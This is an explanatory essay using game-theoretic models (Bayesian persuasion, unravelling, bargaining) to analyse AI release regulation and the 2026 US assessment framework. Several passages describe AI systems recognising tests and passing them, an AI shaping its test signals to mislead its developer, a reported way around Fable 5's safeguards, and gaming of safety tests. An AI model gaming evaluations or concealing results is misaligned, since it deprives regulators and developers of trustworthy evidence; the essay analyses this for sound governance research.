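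The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The probability that an implicated defendant is guilty is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, and the judge convicts. Overall, she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty, knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and reasons correctly.

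Bayes' rule requires only that the possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that for any set of beliefs that meets this condition, there is a test that produces it. The designer must then find the most profitable way to split the prior into such beliefs.

In the release game, the developer earns nothing when the regulator's belief that the system is safe is below 0.5, 5 when it is at least 0.5 but below 0.875, and 10 when it is 0.875 or higher. Starting from a belief of 0.7, the developer does best with a test that raises the belief to 0.875 with probability 0.8 and lowers it to zero with probability 0.2. A test that passes every safe system and one in three hazardous systems produces this split. The developer then gets 8 on average, and the regulator gets 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.20. A more cautious test could split the belief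 between 0.5 and 0.875 so that the regulator never blocks the system, but the developer would get only about 7.67.

| Evidence | Safe systems that pass | Hazardous systems that pass | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| Public test above | 9 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 6.90 | 1.56 |
| Developer's design | All | 1 in 3 | 8.00 | 1.20 |
| Perfect information | All | None | 7.00 | 2.80 |

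The developer's design has the same pass rates as the behavioural test in the earlier examples, and it has the two properties that Kamenica and Gentzkow found in their example and then generalised. When the regulator blocks the system, it is certain that the system is hazardous. When it allows full release, it has just enough evidence to do so. If it had more, the developer could have let a few more hazardous systems through and still secured full release.

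Control over the choice of test therefore matters even when nobody hides anything. The regulator knows the test's design, sees the result and interprets it correctly, but still does worse than it would with the public test. Checking only for honest reporting would not reveal this problem.

The regulator does at least gain something from the developer's test, whereas the judge is right 70% of the time with or without the investigation. The regulator gains because it can choose restricted release. If it could only allow or block the system, the developer would only need to raise the regulator's belief that the system is safe to 0.8. The developer would then design a test that seven in twelve hazardous systems would pass, and would get 8.75 while the regulator got zero. The option of restricted release therefore benefits the regulator even though no system ends up under it.

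A real developer can't set a pass rate to exactly one in three, but it can choose the benchmark, the passing score, how hard to try to elicit bad behaviour, and often the evaluator. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that these evaluators' independence is in question. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes an audit method for models that recognise tests, warns that if the developer alone defines the conditions, the audit will approve whatever the developer "was already prepared to authorise".

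Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer cannot distort or conceal a result once it exists, but Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the designer publicly chooses how much to observe in private and then decides which verifiable evidence to reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that their method still works when tests cost money, if the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies the case where the two sides start from different beliefs, as informed people do about AI. One of its examples is a drug company choosing which animal tests to run first.

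*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same theory to the gap between an AI system and its developer. The AI is better informed than the human, whose goals differ from its own, and it chooses what signal to send. If a developer's system shaped its test results in this way, the developer would be in the judge's position.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence

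A developer can also rerun a test, but the two sides want to repeat different results. Suppose the errors in a second run of the public test are independent of those in the first. If the developer reruns the test only after failures, its average payoff rises from 6.90 to about 7.46, because some failed systems then pass, which raises the belief to 0.57 and earns them restricted release. The regulator gains only 0.03. If the developer reruns the test only after passes, the regulator's payoff rises from 1.56 to about 2.11, and the developer's falls to about 6.35.

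If the developer repeats the test whatever the first result, its gain and loss cancel exactly and it gets 6.90 again, while the regulator gets about 2.14. The second run is worth 0.58 to the regulator and nothing to the developer, so even a trivial cost would deter the developer if it had to pay for the run.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) fully models this conflict, with drug approval as its main application. A firm tests a product continuously and everyone sees the results. The results drift upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, with random noise, so the two sides' shared belief moves up and down until somebody stops the testing. The firm pays a constant rate for research and earns the same from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both sides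 are impatient, and there is no middle option between approval and rejection.

Henry and Ottaviani's benchmark comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s worked out when a single decision-maker should stop collecting evidence. The decision-maker rejects the product if belief in it falls to a lower standard, approves it if belief rises to an upper standard, and keeps testing in between. The benchmark applies this rule to an imaginary planner who controls both research and approval, pays for the research, and gives equal weight to the firm's and the evaluator's payoffs.

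They then divide the planner's job between the two sides. The firm always controls the lower standard, since nobody can make it continue research it wants to abandon. The upper standard depends on what each side can commit to.

In one arrangement, the firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application. It stops testing as soon as the belief reaches the point where an evaluator who had to decide immediately would be indifferent between approval and rejection. That belief is 0.8 in the release game without the restricted option. As research costs and impatience shrink towards zero, the firm's payoff approaches its payoff under Kamenica and Gentzkow's best design. The firm doesn't have to commit to a design in advance, because choosing when to stop testing gives it the same power.

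If the evaluator can instead turn an application down and wait for more evidence, it requires more confidence that the product is good before approving it, since the firm pays for the research. Approval is then harder for the firm to get, so it gives up sooner on products with poor early results. The evaluator approves fewer bad products but also loses some good ones that the firm abandons.

An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance will choose a somewhat lower one than an evaluator that can't. Lowering the standard slightly does the evaluator almost no harm, because the original was already the best one for the firm's existing behaviour, and the evaluator benefits when the firm persists longer with its research. Both sides do better as a result. The commitment is hard to keep, though, because once the research is done the evaluator would prefer a higher standard. Henry and Ottaviani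 also cite McClellan's work on rules that can change along the way. The best such rule keeps the standard fixed while the evidence is good and lowers it gradually after bad news, so that the firm doesn't give up.

Which arrangement is best overall depends on the cost of research. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, an evaluator with control keeps researching until the truth is known. In the release game without the restricted option, the two payoffs would then add up to 9.80, compared with 8.75 if the developer chose when to stop. When research is expensive enough, the planner would rather give control to the firm. Too many good products are then abandoned under every arrangement, but the fewest are abandoned when the firm has control. The evaluator also sets too strict a standard from the planner's point of view, because it ignores the firm's profits.

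This reversal depends on counting a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of harm. If we add the developer's 10 to the regulator's payoffs, full release is worth 14 for a safe system and −6 for a hazardous one. A planner who had to decide at once would approve if the probability that the system is safe were at least 0.3, while the regulator would require 0.8. If the regulator's −16 leaves out many of the people an AI accident would hurt, there is little reason to accept the planner's standard.

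### From drugs to AI

Henry and Ottaviani match their arrangements to stages in American drug law. From 1905 a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using whatever evidence the makers supplied. It could refuse to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research, so the makers effectively chose when to stop their research. In 1937 the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, and the agency gradually gained the power to ask for more.

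The agency's power was still limited because it had only 60 days to examine the evidence and no rules specified how companies should test, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014). After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, a 1962 law let the FDA set standards for every stage of testing. This arrangement comes closest to an evaluator that commits in advance. The FDA can also stop research before it reaches patients. In 2013 it received 1,410 applications to begin human trials and put 8.9% on hold. It eventually authorised half of those it had put on hold.

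Some researchers want a similar system for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration for the most capable systems, but lists groundwork that should come first. Existing law is mostly weaker. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is a transparency law, and developers there still decide when to release their systems, much as drug makers once did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

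The largest difference from drugs is that an AI system may recognise when it is being tested. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, each new result is fresh evidence, so enough research always reveals the truth. But suppose one hazardous AI system in five passes the public test because it recognises the test. The same systems would pass every repeat. After two passes, the regulator's belief that the system is safe would be near 0.9, rather than the 0.98 it would reach if mistakes were independent between tests. Requiring more of the same testing would take time and achieve very little.

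A regulator also needs a way to measure risk before it can set a standard. The FDA can specify a margin of error for a trial, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or refute, as Cotra notes. Without such claims, it's hard for a regulator to commit to a standard in advance, or for a developer to tell whether the regulator has kept to it.

The cost of research, by contrast, would put AI closer to the cheap-research case, where the evaluator's control works best. Clinical trials are very expensive, partly because patients are hard to recruit, as Henry and Ottaviani note, whereas software can run thousands of tests on an AI system without recruiting anyone. But delay has the same effect in the model as a research cost, and even a few weeks of it may hurt developers racing against rivals. For most frontier releases, delay probably matters more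 than the price of the tests.

### When the regulator can act unasked

In most models of regulatory approval, a bad result can't hurt the firm much because the regulator has nothing to reject if the firm doesn't apply. AI regulators often have wider powers. The US government restricted Anthropic's models on its own initiative in June 2026, and the European Commission can act against AI models already on the market.

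Kim (2025), in *The Role of Information and Inequality on Political Institutions*, models a firm whose product is already subject to some rules, where neither the firm nor the regulator knows how strict those rules ought to be. The right degree of leniency is ω, a number between 0 and 1. The firm always prefers more leniency and the regulator less. The firm first chooses a study whose result both will see. Either side may then pay a cost to go to court, which reveals ω and sets the rules accordingly.

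Suppose every value of ω is equally likely, the current rules stand at 0.5 and going to court costs 0.1. The firm gains from going to court if it expects ω to be above 0.6, and the regulator gains if it expects ω to be below 0.4. The firm would prefer a study that reveals ω whenever it is above 0.6 and reveals nothing otherwise. But if that study revealed nothing, the regulator would expect ω to be 0.3 on average and go to court. The firm's best study therefore reveals ω only when it is above 0.8. When this study reveals nothing, the regulator expects an average of 0.4, which is just high enough to keep it out of court, but the firm gives up the cases it could have won between 0.6 and 0.8.

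Suppose instead that the current rules are more lenient, at 0.7. Without a study, the regulator expects 0.5 and goes to court. The firm's best strategy is a study that exposes only its worst cases, those below 0.2. If the study exposes nothing, the regulator then expects an average of 0.6 and leaves the rules alone. Kim suggests that this may explain why firms in serious controversies sometimes commission studies that could damage them. A company that volunteers bad news may therefore be no better informed than its regulator.

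The regulator sometimes prefers a study designed by the firm to no study. Without further information, a confident firm would always go to court, but the study makes it more selective about doing so.

### Signs that the developer knows more

Equal uncertainty is an assumption, and a regulator should look for evidence against it, such as how the developer responds to the offer of a fair public test. In the release game, a developer that doesn't know its system's type raises its expected payoff from 5 to 6.90 by accepting the test. A developer that knows its system is safe expects 9 from accepting, and one that knows its system is hazardous expects 2. Refusal therefore suggests that the developer knows its system is hazardous, though it may also refuse because it fears leaks or prefers to remain ignorant.

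Results offered outside the agreed test can also be revealing. Kim finds that when the firm already knows ω, its best study often no longer works. In the example with rules at 0.5, a firm that privately knew ω was 0.7 would do better to disclose this and go to court, for a payoff of 0.6 after costs that the uncertain firm had been willing to forgo.

With enough releases, a regulator could also check whether developers' conduct predicts test results. If developers know no more than the regulator, 69% of systems should pass the public test, whether their developers pushed hard for full release or seemed content with restriction. If only developers who knew their systems were safe had pushed, 90% of their systems would pass, compared with 20% of the others. There are currently too few frontier models for this to work well. Asking developers for a sealed forecast before each test would provide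 more information per model, but a developer with something to hide could forecast 69%.

Records offer more direct evidence. After allegations that the drug company Merck had for years withheld evidence of harm from its painkiller Vioxx, legislators and medical journals pushed for companies to register trials early and disclose the results. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, lets outsiders compare the trials a company began with those it reported. Outsiders can't make that comparison for AI systems that a company uses only internally because, as Kwon and Casper point out, regulators can't independently find out which ones exist. But SB 53 requires large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns. A staff report that contradicted a summary would be strong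 evidence that the company knew more than it had said.

Henry and Ottaviani's conclusions still hold if only the firm sees its test results, provided the firm can prove what it found and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. For AI, the second condition would require a reliable log of how much testing took place. Outsiders currently have to take a lot on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the amount of alarming detail that Anthropic disclosed that August, and found it moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

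## When only one side sees the result

If a developer leaves its worst results out of a report, the conclusions the regulator draws from the omission can hurt the developer as much as the results would have. Suppose, as before, that both sides start with a 0.7 probability that the system is safe. The developer then runs a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe, and only the developer sees the result. It can show the result to the regulator or withhold it, but it can't forge one.

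### What a regulator can infer from silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of situation in separate papers in 1981. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Milgrom about a salesman who may leave things out but may not lie. In the release game, their argument needs four premises:

1. The developer can't forge evidence, so only a developer with a safe system can show a pass.
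2. Showing the evidence costs nothing.
3. The regulator knows that the developer has run the test, so ignorance can't explain silence.
4. The regulator knows that every developer wants the loosest terms it can get, so no other motive can explain silence either.

Suppose every developer stays silent. The regulator's belief stays at 0.7, and every system gets restricted release, which is worth 5 to the developer. A developer with a safe system can get 10 instead by showing that its system passed. Once those developers do so, only developers with hazardous systems are still silent. The regulator infers this and blocks any system whose developer stays silent. On average, the developer gets 7 and the regulator gets 2.80, the same as under perfect information, even though the regulator has no right of access.

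Economists call this *unravelling* because, with more than two grades of evidence, developers leave the silent group in stages, starting with those who have the best evidence. For example, four equally common kinds of test record might put the probability of safety at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. If better evidence always earned slightly better terms, developers with the two best records would disclose them rather than be judged by the group average of 0.70. The average among the silent would then fall to 0.525, so developers at 0.60 would disclose too, leaving only those at 0.45 silent.

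The release game has only three possible terms, so the unravelling can stop partway. If the developers at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 all stay silent, the regulator's belief is about 0.62 and all three get restricted release. None of them gains by showing its record, since the developer at 0.80 would still get restricted release and the one at 0.45 would be blocked. In another equilibrium, the regulator expects every developer with a decent record to show it and blocks the rest, so all those with decent records show them. A regulator that wants the second outcome should probably say early on how it will treat silence.

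### When the developer may have nothing to show

The third premise is doubtful for AI, since outsiders often can't tell which tests a company has run. In 1985, Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped this premise in a model of managers who may or may not have news for investors. Managers with no news can't prove it, so those with bad news can pretend to have none.

Let *q* be the probability that the developer holds conclusive evidence. Developers with evidence of safety show it. The silent group then consists of safe systems without evidence and all the hazardous ones, so

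$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.7(1-q)}{0.7(1-q) + 0.3}$$

At *q* = 0.5, this is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.538, just above the threshold for restricted release. Hazardous systems therefore get restricted release even when their developers know about the hazard. The developer averages 6.75 and the regulator 1.50.

Hiding stops working when *q* is above 4/7, because the regulator's belief after silence then falls below 0.5 and it blocks every silent applicant. This is hard on developers whose systems are safe but untested. The developer's average drops from about 7 just below 4/7 to about 4 just above it, so developers benefit if the regulator thinks their testing is patchy. The regulator's average is about 1.60 on both sides, because restricting and blocking are equally good for it at a belief of 0.5.

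### What a list of tests can do

Suppose the regulator also has a complete list of the tests each developer has run, without the results. If the list includes the conclusive test and the developer won't show the result, the regulator knows the result was unfavorable. If the list doesn't include it, the regulator keeps its belief of 0.7 and restricts the system. With *q* still at 0.5, the regulator's average rises from 1.50 to 1.80 and the developer's falls from 6.75 to 6.00.

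With the list in place, an untested developer still has a reason to test, because it knows no more than the regulator and so gains 2 on average from perfect information, as before. If the test costs less than 2, every developer runs it, the unravelling argument applies to all of them, and the regulator gets its full 2.80.

| What the regulator knows | Terms after silence | Developer | Regulator |
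|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer holds evidence | No release | 7.00 | 2.80 |
| Half hold evidence, but not which half | Restricted release | 6.75 | 1.50 |
| Which half hold evidence | No release if tested, restricted if not | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| Which developers have tested, when testing is nearly free | No release | 7.00 | 2.80 |

In the last row, the regulator does as well as it would with the model's weights and a perfect method of interpreting them, so a right to the list can replace a right to the weights. The list is still internal access of the outside-the-box kind, but a thief couldn't use a leaked list to run the model.

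A list is even more useful when tests are noisy. Take the public test from the previous section, which safe systems pass with probability 0.9 and hazardous ones with probability 0.2. If errors are independent, a developer that runs it five times and shows only the best result can show a pass for 67% of hazardous systems. A regulator that takes the pass for a single run raises its belief that the system is safe to 0.913 and allows full release. The correct belief is about 0.78, at which full release is worth −0.47 to the regulator. The regulator can make this mistake even when the results are genuine, because it doesn't know how many times the developer ran the test.

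This depends on the list being complete. A developer can rehearse a test informally and record it only if it goes well, which recreates Dye's problem. Staff can also get a good idea of a result from training, without running anything that counts as a test. Trial registries in medicine have the same weakness, but a trial with hundreds of patients is harder for a company to hide than an afternoon of computing.

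### Evidence that reveals too much

The second premise, that showing evidence does no harm to the side that shows it, fails when the evidence also reveals something the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries close to war over territory. The first country proposes a split without knowing whether the second country's army is strong. The second could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also learn where its weak point is, and the first country could then attack it there. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive an offer meant for a weak one, and go to war.

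An AI developer's records could have the same drawback. Suppose the records that prove a system safe also contain trade secrets, and the developer would lose 6 if the regulator passed them on. A developer with a safe system gets 10 − 6 = 4 by opening its records, and 5 by staying silent if the regulator responds to silence with restricted release. So there is an equilibrium in which nobody discloses anything, and the payoffs stay at 5 and 0.80.

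DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side make its disclosure and its actions conditional on the other side's commitments. The developer would open its records only to a regulator that had committed to keeping the secrets in them and to allowing full release if the system proved safe. The regulator would commit to blocking any developer that didn't take part. Safe systems then get full release, hazardous ones get none, and the payoffs rise to 7 and 2.80.

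In the general model, each player submits a *device*, a rule that determines what the player discloses and does, given the other players' devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibria of this game produce exactly the payoffs that meet two conditions: some joint plan can produce them, and each player, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. Every efficient outcome that meets the second condition can therefore be reached in equilibrium, including some that unconditional disclosure can't reach. Françoise Forges's earlier work on commitment also required the outcome to give each player a reason to report its type truthfully. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because their players can verify types.

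The theorem is weaker than unravelling in that it identifies which outcomes are possible but not which one will occur. If the developer can punish the regulator only by staying silent, any feasible outcome that gives the regulator at least 0.80 and the developer at least zero is an equilibrium. The two sides would still have to negotiate over which one to choose.

Conditions of this kind can also become circular, with each side waiting for the other to go first. The devices in the main proof avoid this by cooperating only with the exact devices they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct computer programs that are more flexible. Each program runs the others to see whether they would cooperate, and with a small probability ε it stops checking and cooperates anyway, so the chain of checks comes to an end. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. With a top payoff of 10 and ε at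 1%, a cheat could gain at most

$$10\left(\frac{1}{0.99^2} - 1\right) \approx 0.20$$

DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough for this, and describe the model as an ideal standard. An enforceable confidentiality agreement is a modest human version of it. But a court can more easily punish a leak than stop an agency from changing its mind about a release, which an agency that has seen everything may well want to do.

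### When the regulator keeps the result to itself

Suppose the regulator tests the system and the developer doesn't see the result. The test gives a favourable result for 70% of safe systems and 40% of hazardous ones. In earlier examples the regulator chose the terms, but here the developer proposes them once, and the regulator can only accept them or block the release.

| Regulator's result | Probability | Belief that the system is safe | Full release is worth | Restricted release is worth |
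|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.61 | 0.803 | +0.07 | +1.21 |
| Unfavourable | 0.39 | 0.538 | −5.23 | +0.15 |

Blocking is worth zero to the regulator, so it accepts restricted release after either result but accepts full release only after a favourable one. A developer that asks for restricted release gets 5 for certain. If it asks for full release, it gets 10 with probability 0.61, or 6.10 on average. The developer therefore asks for full release.

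The regulator refuses 39% of the time, and the system then stays unreleased even though both sides would have gained from restricted release. If the result were public, the developer would ask for full release after a favourable result and restricted release otherwise, and would average 8.05. The regulator would gain too, but only from 0.04 to 0.10, so the developer bears most of the loss from secrecy.

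Letting the developer make a second offer does not improve the outcome if waiting does not reduce that offer's value. In the equilibria of this two-offer game, the developer still averages 6.10 and 39% of systems still end up unreleased. Suppose the developer plans to ask for full release and, if the regulator refuses, to ask for restricted release. Even a regulator with a favourable result would refuse the first offer, since it gets about 1.21 from restricted release and 0.07 from full release. It would accept the first offer only if waiting destroyed about 95% of the value of the second. But if every regulator refuses, the developer learns nothing from a refusal and asks for full release again.

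The regulator also can't solve the problem by announcing that its result was bad. It would want to make the same announcement after a good result, so the developer has no reason to believe it. Proof would work, because the unravelling argument also applies to regulators. A regulator with an unfavourable result would show it to get an offer of restricted release, which is better than blocking. The developer would then infer from silence that the result was favourable, and ask for full release. But a regulator whose methods are classified may be unable to show its evidence, in which case the developer can infer little from its silence.

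The 39% figure is fragile because a favourable result raises the regulator's belief that the system is safe only just above 0.8, the level at which it accepts full release. If 42% of hazardous systems got favourable results instead of 40%, the regulator would refuse full release after any result. The developer would know this and ask for restricted release, so there would be no refusals. Secrecy does harm when the developer thinks asking for full release is worth the risk of refusal.

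### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In practice both sides may have secrets. The developer may know how much a delay would cost it, and the regulator how worrying its findings are. The best-known result on such bargaining is the theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983). A seller owns one item and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to them, and the other knows only the distribution of possible values. The theorem assumes that:

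- the two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range
- the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile
- both care only about their expected gain in money, and either can walk away once they know their own value
- no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The seller gains by overstating the item's value and the buyer by understating it. Making honesty worthwhile for both requires rewards that add up to more than the trade is worth. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, trading whenever the buyer's value is higher would create an average gain of 1/6, but the rewards would average 1/3. The best workable procedure allows a trade only if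 the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4, and achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to release terms, because several of its conditions fail. A developer's test records and a regulator's findings concern the same system, so they aren't independent. McAfee and Reny (1992) showed that correlated information can remove the inefficiency if the parties can make large payments that depend on each other's reports. Developers and regulators rarely exchange money, though a developer can offer staff or computing time. The theorem also needs a continuous range of types, while the release game has only two, and it assumes the parties can walk away, which a developer can't do if the government can compel it to take part.

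The reason for the inefficiency still applies to release negotiations. When each side has to guess what the other would accept, both have an incentive to sound less willing than they are, and some worthwhile deals will fail. This is a reason to expect friction, but the theorem doesn't show that release negotiations must fail. It fits best when the two sides are negotiating something like the length of a delay, where the developer's commercial loss and the regulator's need for time could be roughly independent. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices avoid the problem altogether, because a side that can verify a claim doesn't have to give the other side an incentive to be honest.

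### The American arrangements of 2026

The closest real case to a secret assessment is the American system set up in 2026. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

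Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). The government finished the voluntary framework by early August, when an official confirmed that it existed but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the framework itself private, although it isn't classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

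Open-source developers were largely left out of that preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), though the framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described even which models it covered as unclear.

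These documents and reports show that the regulator holds information that developers don't, but not how often it withholds a result from the developer concerned, since "as appropriate" could mean always or never. The secrecy covers test questions, thresholds and results, each with a different effect. Secret questions make a test harder to game, secret thresholds leave a developer guessing what to ask for, and secret results cause the refusals in the release game. A government could keep the questions classified and still tell each developer its result, though detailed results might reveal something about the questions.

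Telling a developer its result helps only if the developer has reason to believe it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends using federally funded research centres as assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. In the release game, an assessor that both sides trusted could confirm an unfavourable result without revealing how the government obtained it.

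The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how a regulator's evidence can fail to persuade. Anthropic released the models on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards.

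The evidence seems to have come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic shared the report with, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to the official letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

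The release game, in which the terms loosen as the two sides compare evidence, seems a poor fit for this case. Anthropic had seen what it believed was the relevant report on the day of the order, so the government was hardly the only observer. The two sides apparently looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant. A model in which both sides start with the same odds rules out that disagreement unless one of them knew something more. The new filter also changed the system itself.

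Politics may also have mattered. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities, according to Lawfare. Most of the detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present the evidence as weak.

OpenAI's experience is closer to the model. The company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened other developers. Adam Conner wrote both that piece and the October article on the framework's open questions, so the two reflect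 one person's opinion.

In this case the government avoided a refusal by telling OpenAI what it wanted. The release game suggests a drawback to this approach. A regulator prefers restricted to full release after either result, so it would make the same request in both cases, and the developer couldn't infer from the request that the findings were bad. No public information shows which kind of finding, if any, led to the government's request.

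In September the White House also tried to control who else could test new models. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

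In the release game, the American regulator would have wanted the British test to come first. Suppose the institute runs an independent test as accurate as the American one, and both the developer and the American regulator see the British result before the developer makes its single offer. The developer asks for full release after a good British result and restricted release after a bad one. Either way, the regulator agrees only if its own secret result is favourable. The regulator's average payoff rises from 0.04 to about 0.75, while the developer's falls from 6.10 to about 5.0. The example leaves out leaks, espionage and national pride, any of which might explain the original request better than a calculation about evidence.

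## When the developer knows more and only behaviour is visible

So far, developers and regulators have been able to choose tests, repeat them and hide their results, but not change how a system performs on a given test. A developer that knows its system is hazardous has a reason to game the test, and a regulator that sees only behaviour can't tell a gamed pass from a genuine one.

### A test that the developer can game

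As before, safe systems pass the public test with probability 0.9 and hazardous ones with probability 0.2. The developer now knows from the start whether its system is safe or hazardous, and it can game the test at a cost of 1, which raises a hazardous system's pass rate to 0.9. Gaming doesn't change a safe system's pass rate, which is already 0.9. The regulator knows that gaming is possible and what it costs, but sees only whether the system passes.

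Developers with hazardous systems can't all behave the same way in equilibrium. If none of them gamed the test, a pass would earn full release and a failure would lead to a block, as before. Gaming would then raise the chance of getting 10 by 0.7, a gain of 7 for a cost of 1, so they would all do it. If they all gamed the test, safe and hazardous systems would pass equally often and the result would carry no information. The regulator would then restrict every system, so developers would have no reason to pay for gaming.

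In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. Let *g* be the probability that a developer with a hazardous system games the test. Its system then fails with probability 0.8 − 0.7*g*. The regulator is willing to randomise after a failure only if it is indifferent between restricting and blocking, which requires a belief of exactly 0.5:

$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.3(0.8 - 0.7g)} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \tfrac{17}{21} \approx 0.81$$

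The developer must also be indifferent. A pass earns restricted release, worth 5, and a failure earns it with probability *r*. Gaming breaks even when

$$0.7 \times (5 - 5r) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

A pass now raises the regulator's belief only to 0.73, so no system gets full release. The regulator's response to a failure only has to be unpredictable to developers, not decided by a literal coin toss.

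The regulator averages 0.80, the same as with no test. It is indifferent after a failure, so it would do equally well by restricting every system regardless of the result, as it would without a test. The developer averages 4.56, compared with 5 without a test. The cost of gaming accounts for 0.24 of this loss and blocked releases for 0.20. Even a developer with a safe system is worse off, at 4.86, because a safe system sometimes fails and a pass no longer convinces the regulator that a system is safe.

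A regulator that didn't suspect gaming would do much worse. It would allow full release after every pass, every developer with a hazardous system would game the test, and the regulator would average −1.80. In equilibrium, the regulator's suspicion prevents that loss, but the test still has no value.

Both sides would do better if the regulator could commit to a rule. Suppose it promised full release after a randomly chosen two in seven passes, and restricted release after all other passes and every failure. A pass would then be worth only 1.43 more to the developer than a failure, and 0.7 × 1.43 is 1, so gaming would only break even. If developers then stopped gaming, the regulator would average 0.92 and the developer 5.99. But the regulator would want to break both parts of the promise, because without gaming every pass justifies full release and every failure justifies a block.

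### What a higher gaming cost achieves

The equilibrium changes with the cost of gaming, *c*.

| Cost of gaming | Hazardous systems gamed | After a pass | After a failure | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 81% | Restricted | Restricted with probability 1 − *c*/3.5, otherwise blocked | 0.80 | Falls from 5.00 to 3.45 as *c* rises |
| 3.5 to 7 | 14% | Full with probability *c*/3.5 − 1, otherwise restricted | Blocked | 1.08 | Rises from 3.45 to 6.90 |
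| Above 7 | None | Full | Blocked | 1.56 | 6.90 |

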